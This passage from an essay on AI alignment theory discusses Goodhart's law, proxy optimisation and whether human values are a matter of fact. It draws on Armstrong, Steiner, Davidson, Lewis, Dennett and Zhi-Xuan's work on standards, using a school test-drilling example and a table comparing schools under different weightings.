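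This bound assumes that the reward for one outcome gives no information about the reward for any other. Marklund and colleagues also consider clusters of similar outcomes that share a reward, and argue that the bound can stay very large, but they treat different clusters as unrelated. Human values probably generalise across clusters. For example, a designer who objects to blackouts almost certainly objects to poisoned reservoirs too.

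None of the proofs depends on where the true reward function r* comes from. Someone who doubts that any designer has such a function can accept all the proofs and still deny that they describe real designers.

Neth concludes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this kind of result needn't require much realism. Utility functions normally have no natural zero or unit, so the results don't need a unique set of numbers. In his example, two goods x and y are worth x + y, and limited resources mean that 2ˣ + 2ʸ can't exceed 20. For the school, x could be the knowledge that the test covers and y everything else in a general education. A school with 3 units of each has a total of 6, and the best possible school has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the first school maximises x alone, it gets 4.25 units of tested knowledge and nothing else, so its total falls from 6 to 4.25. But a school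 that started with 2 units of each would gain slightly from the same drilling, from a total of 4 to 4.25.

The example still requires a correct way to weigh tested knowledge against everything else, and people who disagree about the two schools disagree about what that weighting is.

### A value that the procedure defines

Armstrong thinks that many papers on value learning offer a procedure and claim, without justification, that it finds people's true reward. To justify that claim, they would have to show that the true reward is a matter of fact, like the existence of the orbiting teapot, rather than a matter of definition, like the disputed 1986 match.

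He sees a practical advantage in treating the procedure as a definition. An engineer who believes in a true reward will respond to an odd result by trying to make the procedure converge better, while one who has only the procedure will ask whether it is a good definition of human values. If the official result defines who won a match, for instance, it does so even when the referee has concealed a foul. That definition may be acceptable to a bookmaker who has to pay out bets, but not to a coach who teaches fair play. Similarly, an employer with thousands of applications might reasonably define "educated" as "passed the test".

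The law often works this way. Courts need a fixed age of majority even though people don't suddenly mature on their eighteenth birthday, and legislators can compare the consequences of different ages without believing that one of them is the true one.

If passing the test defines education, then the drilled students are educated, and there is no separate true reward for the score to miss. Anyone who objects to the drilling is judging that definition by some other standard. Armstrong wants people to judge definitions, so he needs such standards too, though he doesn't need a single correct one.

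### Several acceptable readings

Steiner gives up the single standard. People are physical systems, and inferring values from a physical system requires choices, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. He thinks there is no privileged way to make these choices. He calls the usual version of Goodhart's law, which compares a machine's values with fixed human values, *Absolute Goodhart*. His replacement, *Relative Goodhart*, compares one way of inferring human values with other reasonable ways. If a machine makes the world extremely good by one interpretation, the result is often bad by others.

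Neth's numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose people disagree about how much weight tested knowledge should have in a general education, and that each weight is one interpretation of V. The table gives each school's weighted average.

| School | Tested knowledge | Everything else | Weight 30% | Weight 50% | Weight 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Best balanced | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
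| Knows more, argues less | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Argues more, knows less | 2 | 4 | 3.4 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Drills for the test | 4.25 | 0 | 1.27 | 2.12 | 2.97 |

Drilling is worse than the balanced school on every interpretation that gives tested knowledge less than about 71 percent of the weight, so people can call it a failure without agreeing on the true weight. They can also agree that the best balanced school improves on the balanced one, but not about the two schools in the middle. On Steiner's view, there may be nothing further to find out about those two.

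A reader of Steiner's first post objected that Goodhart's law does not require a real V. The reader saw the law as an impossibility argument, which is stronger if it grants the other side every favorable assumption. If a proxy fails even when true values exist, the problem can only get harder, or at least different, when they don't. The reader also said that most of Steiner's points show that true values would be hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner replied that he was mainly criticizing the naive picture in which people have a utility function and one can score a machine against it. He wanted to know how to talk formally about misalignment without such a standard.

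The reader is right that a theorem about true values can be useful even if there are none. But a proof that a proxy fails when there are true values doesn't show that it fails when there are none, and the second case isn't clearly harder. Steiner thinks it may be easier, because a machine then only has to land somewhere in a "fuzzy blob" of acceptable values, not hit a tiny target. In the table, the best balanced school lands in the blob. A realist could answer that a slightly wrong exchange rate does little harm in this example anyway. Whether the blob is easier to hit depends on how quickly small errors become large ones under strong optimisation.

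Steiner also draws practical advice from his view. A machine might have ten models of someone's taste in food, nine of which rate a strange new meal at 2 out of 10 while the tenth rates it at 1,000. If the machine treats the models as equally likely guesses about one true taste, the meal averages 101.8 and the machine orders it. Steiner would give more weight to the pessimistic ratings, which would keep the machine in situations where the models broadly agree. He thinks this caution makes no sense if one model is true. That seems too strong, since a realist who saw a rating of 1,000 out of 10 would also suspect the model had broken down.

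Another of his examples is harder for Absolute Goodhart to explain. Whenever human moral intuitions are evenly balanced, a machine picks whichever option leads to more paperclips. The options are equally good by V, so V gives no reason to object to the choice, yet the machine's method seems bad. People have what Steiner calls *meta-preferences*, which include wishes about how a machine should interpret them and settle conflicts among their preferences.

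A machine has to infer these from what people say and do, which it can't interpret without already having some way of interpreting people. Steiner accepts this circularity and says that one has to start somewhere. But the result depends heavily on where one starts. Nora's behaviour also fits the interpretation that she wants seawater, and someone has to rule that interpretation out before comparing the reasonable ones.

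### How philosophers choose an interpretation

Donald Davidson discussed this kind of choice in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He imagined an interpreter among people whose language is completely unknown. The interpreter can tell which sentences the speakers accept and when, but has to work out what the sentences mean and what the speakers believe at the same time. Suppose someone accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean "it's raining", or it may mean "it's dry" and the speaker is always wrong about the weather. This is the same problem as Nora's reversed planner and reward. Davidson's solution, the *principle of charity*, was to interpret people so that they come out mostly consistent and mostly right, as the interpreter sees it. He thought some choice between interpretations would remain, but compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

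David Lewis published a paper with the same title a year later. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that they be roughly the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. In a 1983 paper, he explained that such principles favour interpreting someone as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday and, if they were, a life that lasts an even number of weeks. If two very different interpretations ever satisfied all the known principles perfectly, Lewis would have concluded that some principles were still missing.

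Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is closer to Steiner's view. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. People do this with chess computers as well as with each other. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts something's behaviour, there is no further question about whether it really has beliefs and desires. He accepted that two interpretations could both work well and still disagree, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

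Charity is what value-learning researchers call a normative assumption. It rules out seawater and the reversed reward, which Occam's razor couldn't do, but it is less helpful with Nora's evening tea. An interpreter who wants her to be right as often as possible will conclude that she prefers tea, even if she avoids coffee because of a false belief about sleep. Davidson and Lewis both allowed for explainable mistakes, so their interpreter could attribute that belief to her if she had read it in a magazine. The interpreter then has to judge which mistakes are understandable. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales is also too reassuring here, because a helper that picked the wrong one of these two explanations would bring her the wrong drink.

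### Standards instead of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at. A preference ranks one option above another without giving the reasons. People construct their preferences from values such as beauty, humour and health. If we knew only that a parent preferred one school to another, we would have little idea what the parent would think of a third. Sometimes people's values don't produce a ranking at all. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk poverty and a materially secure one without political freedom may find that neither is better and that the two are not equally good.

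Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each machine meet standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant, for example, wouldn't assume it knows for certain what someone values. It would help them understand a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and might refuse to harm others. They point out that companies already do something like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than say what they want for themselves.

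The school example shows why this approach is appealing. Even if students, parents and the education ministry all wanted high scores above everything else, someone who taught only the 100 answers would be a bad teacher. The approach also allows ordinary rewards in narrow tasks, such as shopping for groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one thing against another.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. *Constructive Alignment* points out that if the only test is whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent and legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction. It proposes a minimum standard under which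 AI should, for instance, be accurate rather than flattering. But it justifies this standard by what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter, and that aspiration seems to be a preference too.

Standards don't remove the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preference data as a way for machines to learn an approximation of a standard, and strong optimisation can make an approximation of "helpful" diverge from helpfulness, just as it made the test score diverge from education. We can also ask whether there is one true standard of good teaching for a proxy to miss. But when a negotiated standard is unclear, people can at least ask those who wrote it what they meant, or negotiate again.

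### Hume's gap and two kinds of norm

Armstrong and Mindermann are only partly right to compare their theorem to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The theorem seems to concern a step from one fact, what Nora does, to another, what she wants. "Nora wants coffee in the evening" isn't a claim about what ought to happen, since someone can accept it and still deny that anyone should bring her coffee.

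An unreliable thermometer presents the same difficulty. Its reading depends on both the temperature and its errors, so if the errors can be of any size, any reading is consistent with any temperature. That doesn't make temperature a matter of "ought". Hume's point is also broader than the theorem, because it covers every fact about the world, including facts about brains, while the theorem covers only behaviour.

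The comparison has some merit, though. The planner contains Nora's mistakes, and calling something a mistake implies that she should have acted differently, given her aims. This "should" belongs to rationality, not morality. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes a branch of philosophy that treats morality as one of several normative domains, alongside practical rationality and the theory of knowledge. The same action can be right in one domain and wrong in another.

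If no fact about Nora determines what counts as a mistake for her, the theorem resembles Hume's gap. If some fact in her head does determine it, her case is more like the thermometer's, and the observer just lacks information. The proof is valid in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is correct.

Norms for interpreting a mind differ from moral norms about what to promote. In one of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples, someone could buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. If this person donates, it may be because people are dying or because donating makes the donor look good. An interpreter needs norms to choose between these explanations. But even if every interpreter decides that the donor wanted to look good, that doesn't determine whether a helper should arrange more public praise, encourage the donor to think about the patients instead, or leave the donor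 alone.

The same is true of more systematic methods. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest interpreting people as making rational use of limited time and attention. On this approach, a habit may be a sensible way to save planning effort, and choices that someone has considered for longer are better evidence of what they want. They think this may identify people's preferences where simplicity failed. Even if it succeeds completely, and the father does want top marks for his daughter however unhappy that makes her, the school still has to decide how much his wish should count against hers.

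In practice, moral views can also influence the interpretation. Lewis's interpreter attributes to Karl roughly the desires that Karl ought to have. An interpreter who thinks heroin is worthless will therefore be quicker to call someone's desire for it a mistake. The interpreter may well be right, but is then presenting a judgement about what is good as a finding about what the person wants.

### Angels that push particles

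In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as Einstein's equations require. The two theories make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative probability. Occam's razor favours general relativity, but the choice makes no practical difference, because an engineer who believed in the angels would make the same calculations.

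Rewards that fit the same behaviour stop being interchangeable in this way once a machine maximises one of them. A reader of the post gave the example of a friend who gets drunk and knocks over someone's dresser. If the friend is always rational, he must have wanted the dresser on the floor, and a machine that served this wish would help him knock over the next one. If drink makes him clumsy, the machine should hold the furniture steady. Both accounts can predict that he will complain about the machine's help, because the first treats the complaint as another step in his plan.

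The contrast doesn't depend on a special feature of physics, however. Theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for anyone who uses only the predictions, but another reader noted that someone who cared about angels might act differently depending on which of the two theories they believed. Likewise, a café deciding how much coffee to stock can use any account that fits Nora's behaviour, but a helper can't.

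### Evidence from inside the head

Since the theorem assumes that an observer sees only behaviour, a realist might hope to find the reward by examining the brain, and this would surely help. If researchers could show that a belief about coffee and sleep was active whenever Nora turned down an evening cup, and that she accepted the cup when they suppressed that belief, few people would still say that she just prefers tea.

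But, as with Armstrong's test for anchoring, researchers would first have to identify the relevant parts, in this case the brain activity that counts as the reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several things that people call by that name, including how desirable a state is in itself, a biological signal that promotes learning, and how useful a state is as a means to something else. One of these can occur without another. In experiments that began in the 1980s, Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food, though their faces still showed the normal signs of enjoying sugar. If seeking and enjoying depend on different processes, a helper couldn't learn from a more detailed scan which of them to treat as what the rat wants. The same problem would arise with a person who craves heroin but no longer enjoys it.

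In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of his series, Steiner suggests that even someone who knew the exact state of his own brain might be able to draw different inferences about what he wants. Similarly, someone who knows all of a thermostat's wiring can describe it as keeping a room at 20 degrees or as keeping a metal strip at a certain angle. Lewis gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, including those about his brain, and still needed charity and the other principles to infer Karl's desires.

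So brain evidence would require a further assumption, though perhaps a modest one. Neuroscientists might find a single quantity that tracked the appeal of every option, controlled what people chose, and matched what they said they wanted after careful thought. Few people would then object to calling that quantity the reward, just as few object to reading temperature from a column of mercury. If neuroscientists instead find many quantities that favour different options, people will disagree about which one is the reward, much as they already disagree about whether a user's clicks or stated wishes should determine what a feed shows.
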